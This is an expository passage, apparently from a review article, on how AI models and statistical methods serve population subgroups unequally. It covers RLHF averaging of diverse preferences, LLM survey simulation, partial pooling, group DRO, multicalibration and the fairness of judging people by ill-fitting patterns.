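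Suppose 90% of the comparisons come from a majority who prefer answer A 80% of the time, and 10% come from a minority who prefer B 80% of the time. Raters then choose A in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons, so the reward model scores A about 1.05 points above B. A reward model trained only on the minority's comparisons would score B about 1.39 points above A. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward model cannot align a language model with groups whose preferences differ.

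The next step can make the imbalance worse. The standard training objective balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model, and its best solution is

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^((score of A − score of B) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model gave A and B equally often, a β of 1 would produce A 74% of the time, the same as its share of the comparisons. A β of 0.25 would produce A 98.5% of the time. The minority would then almost never see the answer it prefers, although raters chose that answer in 26% of comparisons.

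A smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its preferences are more consistent. If 60% of comparisons come from people who prefer A only 55% of the time, and 40% come from people who prefer B 95% of the time, raters choose A in only 35% of comparisons and B gets the higher score. A reward model can learn both tastes if the user's request reveals which one applies. The problem arises when people with different tastes make identical requests, as with the latent subgroups described earlier.

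*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on variation in models' outputs, reports that averaging over diverse preferences produces models that fail to distinguish between users. This problem has led to research on "pluralistic alignment", which aims to serve people with different values. *MaxMin-RLHF* proposes maximising the reward of the worst-served group, a form of worst-group training.

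### How much of the variation a group explains

Some researchers report that models do not flatten groups at all. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B on ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. They gave the models real respondents' demographic profiles and compared the answers using a statistic called eta-squared:

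η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

One measure of uniformity within groups is the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. It is 0 if every group has the same average answer and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer but the groups differ. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, compared with up to about 67% in the language models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, they explained about 10% among real Americans and 60–69% in the models' answers.

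These are extreme cases. For the median combination of question and grouping in the US survey, the models' figure was about 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the real one, depending on the model and prompt. But the error was nearly always in the same direction and was no smaller in larger models.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models stereotype groups rather than "flatten" them. They use "flattening" to mean blurring the differences between groups, whereas Wang and colleagues use it to mean reducing the differences within each group. A model can exaggerate the differences between groups while making each group too uniform, and either error raises η². The table shows this for two invented groups of equal size.

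| | Gap between group averages | SD within each group | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Wider gap | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Less spread | 0.25 | 0.35 | 11% |
| Wider gap and less spread | 1 | 0.35 | 67% |

A high η² therefore does not show which error a model is making. Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps directly. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave one answer per person, the median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real gap in the US survey and 2.5 times in the world survey. On one question about whether governments should provide for people, real answers differed by less than 5 percentage points between education levels, while the model's answers differed by 74 points.

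The simulated answers were also no more accurate than predictions from a simple table of how people with each demographic profile usually respond. On the US questions, the table and the best language model each predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly, while a logistic regression predicted 62.2%. On the world survey, the language models were at least 11 percentage points less accurate than the table.

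When Chen and colleagues asked for percentages instead of one person's answer, the models estimated how common each answer was overall much better. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites earlier research that similarly found that models describe a group's distribution of opinions better than they simulate it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, however, asking for percentages did not remove the exaggerated differences between groups.

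*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) found that exaggeration depends on whether a model answers as a member of a group or predicts what the group will say. The study used inkblots and abstract art, which have no established meaning for any group. People and two models listed the objects, ideas and feelings that each image brought to mind, and predicted what groups such as Republicans and Democrats, or city and country people, would list. Two language models then tried to tell from the words alone which of two groups an answer came from, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

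| | Correct guesses when answering for oneself or as a group member | Correct guesses when predicting a group's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46–60% | 57–79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51–83% | 71–99.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 56–84% | 72–97% |

Real groups saw nearly the same things in the images. People expected moderate differences between groups, and the models produced much larger ones. The instructions probably encouraged this by falsely stating that research had found differences between the groups, but people and models received the same statement.

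Within each group, the models' answers also varied less than people's. This remained true when the researchers gave GPT-4o mini a person's real answers for three images and asked it to predict their answer for the fourth.

### Crossed identities

People belong to many groups at once, and simulated respondents are most attractive for combinations of groups that surveys rarely reach. A typical wave of a major US survey panel includes only about thirty Black Republicans. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, tested whether models use every identity in a profile that combines several. They gave eight models questions from 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel and asked how many of 1,000 imaginary people with a given profile would choose each answer. They then compared the results with real respondents' answers.

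The study used the models' errors to infer which identities influenced an answer. Suppose a model overstates support for a policy by 10 points among young people and understates it by 6 points among women. Its error for young women should be about +4 points if it uses both their age and gender, but about +10 if it uses only their age.

For profiles with two identities, the error for a single identity was the better match in 75–81% of cases. Chance affects this figure, so the researchers also ran the test on artificial data. There, a single identity was the better match in 40% of cases when both identities had an equal influence and 84% when only one did. GPT-4o-mini's result of 78% was much closer to the second figure. For profiles with three identities, the combination of all three was the best match in only 8–10% of cases, compared with 67% for artificial data in which all three counted.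 The errors for these profiles therefore usually resembled those for one or two identities.

The two newest models did no better. On a smaller set of questions, a single identity was the better match in 79% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Telling GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to combine both identities, or to reason step by step, did not help.

Among real people, the effects of two identities on opinion roughly add up. The models kept the more influential identity only slightly more often than chance. They dropped race and religion too often, although these had the strongest effects on real opinion. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, this mostly affected minorities. The model dropped identities such as Black, Hispanic, Asian and Jewish too often, and White too rarely.

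The base version of Llama-3.1-8B already tended to drop race, and instruction tuning hardly changed this. The error therefore seems to come from the original training text, even though instruction tuning removed most of the spread in Ziaei's tests.

The simulations would be inaccurate even if the models used both identities. Adding up each model's own estimates for single identities gave no better results, because those estimates were already wrong. Real survey results for single identities worked well when added up in the same way. On average, about 6% of a subgroup would have had to change their answers to match the prediction, compared with 24% for GPT-4o-mini's own simulation. A researcher could therefore estimate what Black Republicans think more accurately by combining real survey results for Black people and for Republicans than by using a model's simulation.

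In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's study, the distributions that models stated were more spread out within each group than the real ones, which counts against the usual account of flattening. They conclude that flattening occurs between groups rather than within them. Their result may differ from Wang and colleagues' because the tasks differed. A model dividing 1,000 people among several answers can hedge by assigning some to each, while a model answering as one person must give a single answer and may give the same one every time. The evidence for flattening within groups is therefore strongest for models that answer as individuals.

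### Which groups look most alike

Lee and colleagues (2024) found that language models portrayed members of subordinate groups, especially racial ones, as more alike than members of dominant groups, according to the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025). The survey also describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote stories about people from different groups. Its stories about Chinese people included references to kung fu, and it often described Latina women as passionate or vibrant. Dhingra cites later research that found text about minorities to be more predictable.

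Wang and colleagues argue that the same loss of variety does more harm to groups that others have long portrayed as one-dimensional. A reader who sees uniform descriptions of White men usually has many other sources that show how much White men differ, while a reader who knows few Chinese Americans may have few other sources about them.

Models can also misrepresent how people see a group. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, by Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, compares how five open models and 193 people rated 50 intersectional identities. The models rated marginalised groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. They also matched people's ratings more closely for some groups than for others.

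### Newer models and more detailed profiles

The models released by autumn 2026 do not seem to have solved the problem. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 47 language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, by giving them the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and asking them to answer 68 questions about work. It scored the answers from 0 to 1 on how well they reproduced features of the real survey, such as the distribution of answers, the correlations between questions and the direction of differences between groups.

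The best language model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.813, while a simple statistical model that copied the distributions and correlations in other employees' answers scored 0.824. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and it did not score clearly higher in any of the ten. The survey was small, and the score combines several features, so it does not measure flattening alone.

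The profiles included age, gender, education, job and seven other details, but a regression that used them predicted individual answers only 1% better than the overall frequencies did. People with the same profile disagree too much for a simulator to work out one person's opinion from the profile alone.

Simulations have worked better when researchers gave the model more information about each person. Park and colleagues (2024) gave a model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each of 1,052 Americans. As Ziaei reports, the model reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Training on real answers also helps. Kolluri and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and their best model's predictions for new studies matched the distribution of people's answers 26% better than before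 the training.

However, high accuracy does not guarantee that a model's answers vary as much as people's do. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes "digital twins" that researchers built from detailed data on individuals. The twins reached 88% of the accuracy that people's own consistency would allow, but their answers varied much less than people's. On new kinds of questions, their answers correlated with the real people's at only about 0.2. Dahiya's company, Semilattice, sells simulated audiences and reports better results from training 400 separate models on writing from clusters of similar people, but its main measure of accuracy can also be high when answers vary too little.

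Simulated respondents may still be useful for testing a questionnaire before a real survey. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 32 questions from a 2024 survey. The model ranked the questions fairly well by their average answer, with a correlation of 0.76, and less well by how much people disagreed, at 0.52. It correctly predicted which way racial groups differed on 24 of the 32 questions, but which way ideological groups differed on only 12, which is worse than guessing.

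A small real sample can improve a simulation. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, trained models on a small pilot sample from a survey about COVID-19 misinformation. Compared with prompting alone, this better balanced matching individual answers, overall distributions and the relationships between variables. The match was still closer for some parts of the sample than for others, so a simulation that works for a whole population may not work for every group in it.

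## Methods for serving subgroups, and when they backfire

A developer who finds that a model serves a subgroup badly can train a separate model for the subgroup, train one that also uses some data from other groups, or keep one model for everyone and change how it learns. Sharing more data makes estimates more stable, but it also gives the largest group's pattern more influence over estimates for the other groups. None of these methods can supply information that the records lack, such as the payment history missing from a thin credit file.

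### Separate models

Separate models share nothing between subgroups. In the earlier 90/10 example, the relationship between the feature and the outcome is reversed for the minority, so two separate lines would predict everyone perfectly. Separate models help only when this relationship differs between subgroups. Blattner and Nelson found that they made almost no difference for mortgage applicants, because the features had a similar relationship to default in both groups.

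The drawback of separate models is that each is trained on fewer people. When a linear regression with d coefficients is trained on n people, chance patterns in the data add roughly d/n times the noise variance to its error on new people. With 20 coefficients and a noise variance of 1, this adds about 0.1 for a subgroup of 200 and 0.01 for a subgroup of 2,000. If the pooled model's poor fit adds 0.05 to the subgroup's error, a separate model is better only when the subgroup has more than about 400 people.

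In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) compared separate logistic regressions for each group with a generic one that ignored group membership. They used six clinical datasets and defined most groups by age and sex. The table shows the change in the error rate on new patients, in percentage points, when each group got its own model. A minus sign means fewer errors.

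| Dataset | Patients | Everyone | Group that gained most | Group that did worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 181 | −2.6 | −10.6 | +8.4 |
| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | −7.0 | −21.7 | +7.8 |
| Cardiac patients, eICU records | 1,341 | +0.9 | −13.0 | +8.6 |
| Cardiac patients, MIMIC records | 5,289 | −2.2 | −7.9 | 0.0 |
| Intensive care, by age and HIV status | 7,797 | −0.4 | −3.5 | +23.3 |
| Hospital mortality | 25,366 | −3.2 | −20.8 | +0.6 |

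Separate models reduced the overall error in five of the six datasets, but in four of the six, one group's error rose by more than 7 points. The largest dataset had little of this harm and the second largest had the most, so a large dataset does not guarantee enough data for every group. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the test sets contained only a fifth of the patients. For heart disease, that is about 36 people across four groups.

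### Partial pooling

Partial pooling gives each subgroup its own estimate but pulls it towards the overall average. The formula is the same as the one for shrinking a person's test score, except that sampling error takes the place of signal noise:

estimate = (1 − w) × overall average + w × subgroup's own average

w = variance between subgroups / (variance between subgroups + sampling variance)

The sampling variance is the variance among individuals divided by the number of people in the sample. Suppose the subgroups' true averages have an SD of 5 and individuals within each subgroup have an SD of 20. The table shows the estimate for a subgroup whose sample average is 10 points above the overall average.

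| People in the sample | Sampling variance | Weight on own average | Estimated departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 0.20 | +2.0 |
| 16 | 25 | 0.50 | +5.0 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.86 | +8.6 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.96 | +9.6 |

Partial pooling therefore still treats small subgroups mostly as average. This is usually the best available guess. With 16 people per subgroup, using each subgroup's own average gives an average squared error of 25, as does using the overall average for all of them. Partial pooling reduces the error to 12.5.

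But partial pooling can make estimates less accurate for the most unusual subgroups. If a subgroup's true average is 10 points from the overall average, the expected squared error of its estimate is 31.25 with partial pooling and 25 without. At this sample size, partial pooling makes estimates worse for any subgroup more than about 8.7 points from the overall average. If the true averages follow a normal distribution, about 8% of subgroups are that far away.

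When an analyst shrinks an estimate from a small sample towards an average, the choice of average matters too. The median income was $44,400 for Burmese American households and $85,800 for all Asian American households. Shrinking the Burmese figure halfway towards the Asian American one would give $65,100, which is nearly 50% too high.

Developers must also decide which parts of a model to share across people. Bi and colleagues describe a study of 183 people in which personalised models of depressive symptoms based on smartphone data predicted mood better than a population-wide model. In a year-long study of 24 young adults, however, most of a model's predictive power came from knowing who the participant was, and individual patterns of behaviour added little. A model in that situation could give each person their own baseline and use the same slopes for everyone.

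Data from groups that share one of a small subgroup's identities can also help a model serve that subgroup. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) tested this with California census data. They trained a neural network on equal-sized samples from one group at a time and measured how well it ranked Black women. The table gives the AUC.

| Prediction task | Trained on Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
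|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Public health insurance | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Travel time to work | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

For income, the network did about equally well whichever group's data it learned from. For insurance, data on a mixture of Black men and White women worked almost as well as data on Black women. For travel time, adding Black women to the mixture still improved the predictions, so their pattern seems partly distinct from those of the other two groups. The results were somewhat noisy. Wang and colleagues warn that relying too much on borrowing from other groups can hide the distinct effects of belonging to several marginalised groups.

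### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, keeps one model for everyone but changes its goal. Instead of the average loss over all people, it minimises

the largest, over all groups, of the average loss within the group

In practice, the algorithm repeatedly gives more weight to whichever groups currently have high losses. A group's size no longer determines its influence.

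Group DRO protects minorities, but it can make predictions much worse for the majority. In the 90/10 example, the pooled slope of 0.8 gives the majority an error of 0.04 and the minority 3.24. Group DRO would set the slope to zero, which gives both groups an error of 1. The minority's error falls by more than two thirds, but only because the model no longer uses the feature. Changing the groups' weights can't produce a rule that suits both groups if no such rule exists.

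The method can also prioritise a group whose error it can hardly reduce. Suppose the majority's outcome follows a slope of 1 with no noise, while the minority's follows a slope of 0.5 with a noise variance of 2. The pooled slope is 0.95. The minority always has the larger error because of the noise, so group DRO fits the minority's slope of 0.5. This reduces the minority's error by 9%, from 2.20 to 2, but multiplies the majority's by 100, from 0.0025 to 0.25. Suriyakumar and colleagues similarly criticise methods that equalise performance, because they may do so by making predictions worse for the groups that the model served well.

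A large neural network can fit every training example perfectly. It then has no training loss in any group, so the algorithm has no worst-off group to prioritise, even if the network's error rates on new people differ widely between groups. Sagawa and colleagues, who developed the method for neural networks in 2020, therefore stressed regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data.

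Finally, group DRO protects only the groups that a developer specifies in advance. It cannot give extra weight to a latent subgroup.

### Finding the groups during training

Liu and colleagues developed ROME, a method that looks for such subgroups while training the model. Its main version is a mixture of experts, in which a router sets how much each of several small networks contributes to a prediction. The router receives sensitive attributes such as race and sex. The small networks receive only the other features, because laws or company policies may restrict the direct use of sensitive attributes in predictions, though these attributes still affect the result through the router.

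Training minimises a combination of the average loss and the loss of the worst-off group that the router has found:

0.95 × average loss + 0.05 × worst-group loss

Liu and colleagues tested ROME on three datasets, one each on law students, crime in American communities, and the US population. They did not know the true latent groups, so they measured the error in the worst-off subgroup defined by recorded attributes. The table compares two versions of ROME with ordinary neural networks and with the better of two existing fairness methods.

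| Worst-group error | Law students | Communities | US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without sensitive attributes | 0.830 | 0.0326 | 0.0053 |
| Better existing fairness method | 0.827 | 0.0298 | 0.0053 |
| ROME, router sees only sensitive attributes | 0.814 | 0.0287 | 0.0047 |
| ROME, router sees all features | 0.813 | 0.0271 | 0.0049 |
| Ordinary network with sensitive attributes | 0.818 | 0.0285 | 0.0046 |

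On three datasets, the better version of ROME reduced worst-group error by about 2%, 9% and 11% compared with the better fairness method. But an ordinary network that used sensitive attributes directly did nearly as well on two of the datasets and slightly better on the third. Much of ROME's advantage therefore seems to come from letting these attributes influence the prediction. Its benefit is clearest where developers aren't allowed to use them directly.

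A simpler version of ROME fits a straight line to each latent group. In simulations with four hidden groups, it reduced the worst-group error by 11% compared with a pooled regression, even though half of the initial group assignments were random. On the real datasets, it sometimes fit nearly the same line to every group or failed to converge.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration also keeps one model for everyone, but corrects it wherever its predictions are wrong on average for a recognisable set of people. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) because ordinary calibration can miss differences within a group. If half of a group will certainly repay a loan and the other half certainly won't, a model that gives everyone in the group a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated for the group, even though it harms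 the half who would repay.

A developer first chooses a collection of subgroups, which may overlap. A predictor is multicalibrated if, for every subgroup S in the collection and every prediction v,

| average true probability among members of S who are given v − v | ≤ α

where α is the error that the developer will tolerate. The definition allows exceptions for up to a share α of each subgroup, since very few people may receive a particular prediction. As in the auditing method of Kearns and colleagues, the collection contains only subgroups that a fairly simple rule can pick out from the data. These need not involve race, sex or any other sensitive attribute.

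The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any predictor, such as one that gives everyone 50%.
2. Sort the predictions into narrow bands.
3. Look for a subgroup and a band in which the average prediction differs from the actual rate by more than α.
4. Shift the predictions for those people by the difference.
5. Repeat until no such combination remains.

The corrections must be repeated because the subgroups overlap, so correcting one can reveal or create an error in another. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Black women and White men have a 90% chance of repaying, while Black men and White women have a 10% chance. A model that predicts 50% for everyone is calibrated for each race and each gender. The table shows what happens when the developer adds Black women to the collection.

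| People corrected | Black women | White women | Black men | White men | Average squared distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.16 |
| Black women at 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.12 |
| Women at 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Black applicants at 50% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0.04 |
| Men at 50% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0 |

After the first correction, the only women whose prediction is still 50% are White women, so the algorithm can now detect that the 50% prediction for women is wrong. Adding one subgroup therefore leads to correct predictions for everyone.

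The last column also shows why the algorithm stops. When it shifts the predictions for a share q of the population by their average error Δ, the average squared distance from the true probabilities falls by qΔ². In the example, each correction shifts the predictions for a quarter of the applicants by 0.4, so the distance falls by 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04. If everyone's prediction starts at 50%, the distance starts at no more than 0.25, and it can't fall below zero. So if every correction lowers it by at least some fixed amount, the algorithm can make only a limited number of corrections.

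Suppose α is 0.1, the bands are 0.1 wide and every subgroup contains at least 10% of the population. The algorithm ignores any band that contains less than 1% of a subgroup, so each correction affects at least 0.1% of the population. Each correction therefore lowers the distance by at least 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. If the averages are exact, the algorithm must stop within 25,000 corrections, no matter how many subgroups the collection contains.

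The same calculation shows that the corrections improve average accuracy, which many fairness requirements do not. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains that this gain requires a more complex model. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Equalising error rates could force a genetics company to understate Ashkenazi customers' risk. Multicalibration instead requires accurate predictions within both populations, so the company can't rely on ancestry alone if other data distinguish people at high risk from those at low risk.

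The method needs a lot of data and computing time. The number of labelled cases that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove sufficient grows with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, so going from a thousand subgroups to a million only doubles it. But halving the allowed error, α, multiplies it by about 45. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) reports that a newer algorithm reduces this factor to about 8, for a related measure of error, and that no algorithm can do much better. However, that algorithm has to check every subgroup one by one. A faster search would have to solve the same kind of learning problem as Kearns and colleagues' audits, which is computationally hard in the worst case under standard assumptions.

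### Whether multicalibration improves on ordinary training

A model may already be nearly multicalibrated after ordinary training. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They ran 40,000 experiments on eight datasets of tables, images and text, with models ranging from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. Correcting a model after training requires data it was not trained on, so for a fair comparison they added these data to the training set of the uncorrected models. Models that were well calibrated overall after ordinary training also tended to be fairly well calibrated within subgroups.

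Simpler corrections can also work better. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes benchmark tasks on which ordinary calibration methods gave better results within subgroups than holding data back for multicalibration. One such method, isotonic regression, adjusts a model's scores to match observed rates without changing their order.

Other experiments are more favourable to multicalibration. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that it usually reduced errors within subgroups further, except on one dataset where the original model already had few. In *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), corrections were especially useful for models trained on unreliable labels, as these models were initially less well calibrated. A developer could therefore check calibration within subgroups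 first and hold back data for corrections only if the errors are large.

### When group attributes make predictions worse

Adding group membership to a pooled model does not raise the population's average training loss, since the model can ignore it if it doesn't help. But it can still raise the loss for some groups. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained two models to detect sleep apnoea, one with age and sex and one without. The table gives each model's error rates on the training data.

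| | Patients | Without age and sex | With age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Overall error fell by one point, but errors rose for young men and older women, with roughly one extra mistake among the men and three among the women. Suriyakumar and colleagues found the same effects on new patients.

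One cause is that many models add up the effects of each attribute. In an invented example, all 25 young men and all 25 older women have a disease, while none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. A model that doesn't use age or sex predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 mistakes. A model that adds points for being young and for being female can identify the young men and older women who are sick. But young women get both sets of points, so the model wrongly predicts that all 24 have the disease. Mistakes fall from 50 to 24, but all the remaining ones are about young women. A separate term for each combination of age and sex would remove the problem.

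Suriyakumar and colleagues proposed two conditions for the "fair use" of personal information. Each group should get predictions at least as accurate as it would get from a model that did not use the information, and at least as accurate as it would get if its members claimed to belong to another group. Otherwise, people have a reason to withhold their information or lie about it.

The standard type of clinical model violated these conditions for at least one group in four of the six datasets when the researchers measured error rates, and in five when they measured AUC or calibration. None of the ways of including the attributes always avoided the problem. In one dataset, switching to a term for each combination of attributes stopped the harm to older men but harmed older women.

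They then examined predictions of death for 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury. Adding race and sex reduced the overall error by 1.4 points but increased it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men whose recorded race was neither Black nor White. Predictions for this last group would have been 5.6 points more accurate if the men had reported a different race.

A hospital can avoid this harm by using whichever model works best for each group. For Black men, it could use the model without race and sex, or a separate model, which was 15.6 points more accurate. For Black women, a separate model was 33.1 points more accurate. The test set contained only about 400 patients in six groups, so these gains are uncertain. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend using race in a clinical model only when there is evidence that it helps. Hospitals would still need to record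 race to check whether it helps.

### When mitigation targets the wrong subgroups

Rebalancing the training data by sex does not always fix a model that performs worse for one sex. It failed for a chest X-ray model. Later work found that the model relied on chest drains and the wires of heart monitors as signs of disease, and that these were more common in one sex. When researchers balanced the test images for drains and wires, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

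Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, recreated this situation with images of digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photos and online comments. In the X-ray version, a model had to detect fluid around the lungs. The researchers chose training images in which patients with fluid usually had a pacemaker and patients without fluid usually didn't. This pattern held for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test images, pacemakers were unrelated to fluid. An ordinary model's accuracy fell from 89.8% on images like those in training to 65.9% on the test images.

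The researchers then trained 306 models, combining four mitigation methods with up to 15 ways of dividing people into groups. The methods included group DRO and resampling, which shows the model equal numbers of examples from each group. Good groupings raised the AUC by more than 0.10 compared with ordinary training. Grouping by the attribute that showed the disparity, such as sex, made the results worse in 10 of 16 experiments, by as much as 0.14.

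The table shows the effect on the disparity itself, averaged over group DRO and resampling. In the X-ray version, the "disparity attribute" is sex and the "misleading cue" is the pacemaker.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-off group | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Disparity attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
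| Misleading cue and correct answer | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| All three | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping by the disparity attribute was therefore no better than grouping at random. The average harm was small compared with the variation between training runs, but the better groupings clearly helped.

Pacemakers matched the diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other, so however a developer weights the two sexes, pacemakers still match the diagnosis in 80% to 95% of the training data. If the developer gives equal weight to all four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis, they match in exactly half, and the model can no longer gain by relying on pacemakers. Results were similar in all four datasets, including the one made up of text rather than images. The closer a grouping could bring the training data to the test data, the better the model performed, with correlations between 0.73 and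 0.97 in absolute value.

The mitigation methods worked fairly well even when some group labels were wrong. Performance began to decline when more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but group DRO and resampling still beat ordinary training. Splitting useful groups into smaller ones made little difference.

These experiments cover only misleading cues that the researchers planted themselves, not cases where the true relationship between features and outcome differs between groups. Developers also rarely know what causes a disparity. Alloula and colleagues advise them to investigate the model's errors before choosing groups, and to avoid mitigation if they have no idea whether the recorded attributes are relevant.

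### Which identities to include

Training with the most detailed categories available is not always best. Wang and colleagues trained five fairness methods and an ordinary network on census data, treating Asian and Pacific Islander people as one group, two groups or more than ten. In each case, they measured fairness by the largest difference between the detailed groups in how favourably the model scored people who actually had the favourable outcome.

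The detailed labels did not always give the smallest difference. For predicting travel time, the smallest difference, 0.03, came from Kearns and colleagues' method with only two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn chance patterns in small groups, or that some groups are similar enough to share a rule. They excluded groups with fewer than 300 people, so the problem could be worse for smaller groups.

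They also compared three ways of handling people whose race was recorded as "Other": treating them as a separate group, assigning each person to the racial group of the most similar person, and leaving them out of training. Treating them as a separate group often worked best for predicting employment, but not always for predicting income. General knowledge about the category was not enough to predict this, because 97% of people who chose "Other" as their race in the 2000 census also identified as Hispanic, which might suggest that they should always form their own group.

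Wang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the training categories by experiment, guided by knowledge of the people concerned, but always evaluating the model on the most detailed categories available. A method that changes only one or two numbers per group, such as the approval cut-off, can usually handle more groups than one that trains a separate model for each.

For very small groups, developers sometimes repeat existing examples or generate artificial ones. Wang and colleagues warn that this can raise ethical problems even when it improves accuracy. For instance, altering photographs of faces to create more examples of a racial group can resemble blackface. Deciding which subgroups deserve protection is also partly a moral question.

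### False finds in subgroup searches

A developer who checks many subgroups will find some that, by chance, appear to do badly. Suppose a model has a 20% error rate in each of 100 subgroups, and the developer tests it on 25 people from each. On average, the worst-looking subgroup will have a measured error rate of about 42%. If the developer tests each subgroup for a difference at the usual 5% level, about five will appear to differ significantly, although none really does.

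Small subgroups cause most of these errors because their results vary most. Bi and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. A trial compared two drugs for septic shock in 408 patients and found no significant difference in survival. A later search for subgroups suggested that the effect depended on a patient's blood potassium level. Several methods identified potassium, but they all used the same data, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. A test of whether the effect varied was not significant (p = 0.124).

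One safeguard is to find subgroups in one set of data and measure them in another. In the example, the worst-looking subgroup would have an expected error rate of 20% on new people, because its higher rate in the original data was due to chance. Bissoto and colleagues used this method to search for hidden subgroups in chest X-rays. A developer who tests several subgroups on the new data also needs a stricter threshold for significance. Checking Suriyakumar and colleagues' two conditions for six groups takes 36 comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 10%, a simple correction requires a p-value below about 0.003 for each comparison.

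Held-out data lose their value if a developer uses them repeatedly. Multicalibration is especially prone to this problem because each correction changes which people share a prediction, and therefore which sets the algorithm checks next. Taking a new sample for each correction would require far too much data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead use a technique from privacy research, adding random noise to the averages the algorithm receives. The noise keeps the algorithm from learning too much about the people in the sample, so its corrections are more likely to hold for people outside it.

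Error rates measured on held-back data are least reliable for the smallest subgroups. A fifth of the 48 women under 30 in the sleep apnoea data is only about ten people, so one more mistake would raise their measured error rate by 10 points.

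## When judging people by an ill-fitting pattern wrongs them

A model that fits a minority badly makes more mistakes about its members, but a mistake does not always wrong the person it affects. A doctor who follows the best evidence can misdiagnose a patient without treating the patient unfairly. The main arguments that people are wronged when judged by an ill-fitting pattern concern unequal accuracy, respect for individuals, and the group members whom a uniform description leaves out.

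### Unequal accuracy

Hardt wrote in *How big data is unfair* that a classifier is "blatantly unfair" if it sorts the majority accurately but does no better than a coin toss for minorities. The comparison with a college that tosses a coin for minority applicants suggests this argument:

1. An organisation that makes important decisions about people owes each of them the same care.
2. An organisation gives a minority less care if it uses a model that is accurate for the majority but close to guessing for the minority.
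3. Using such a model is therefore unfair to the minority, even if both groups succeed at the same rate.

The college could have read the applications, so it clearly fails to take equal care. A lender may not have a similar option. If one group's credit records contain less information, the lender can take equal care with everyone and still predict less accurately for that group. The second premise therefore holds only when someone could have avoided the difference in accuracy.

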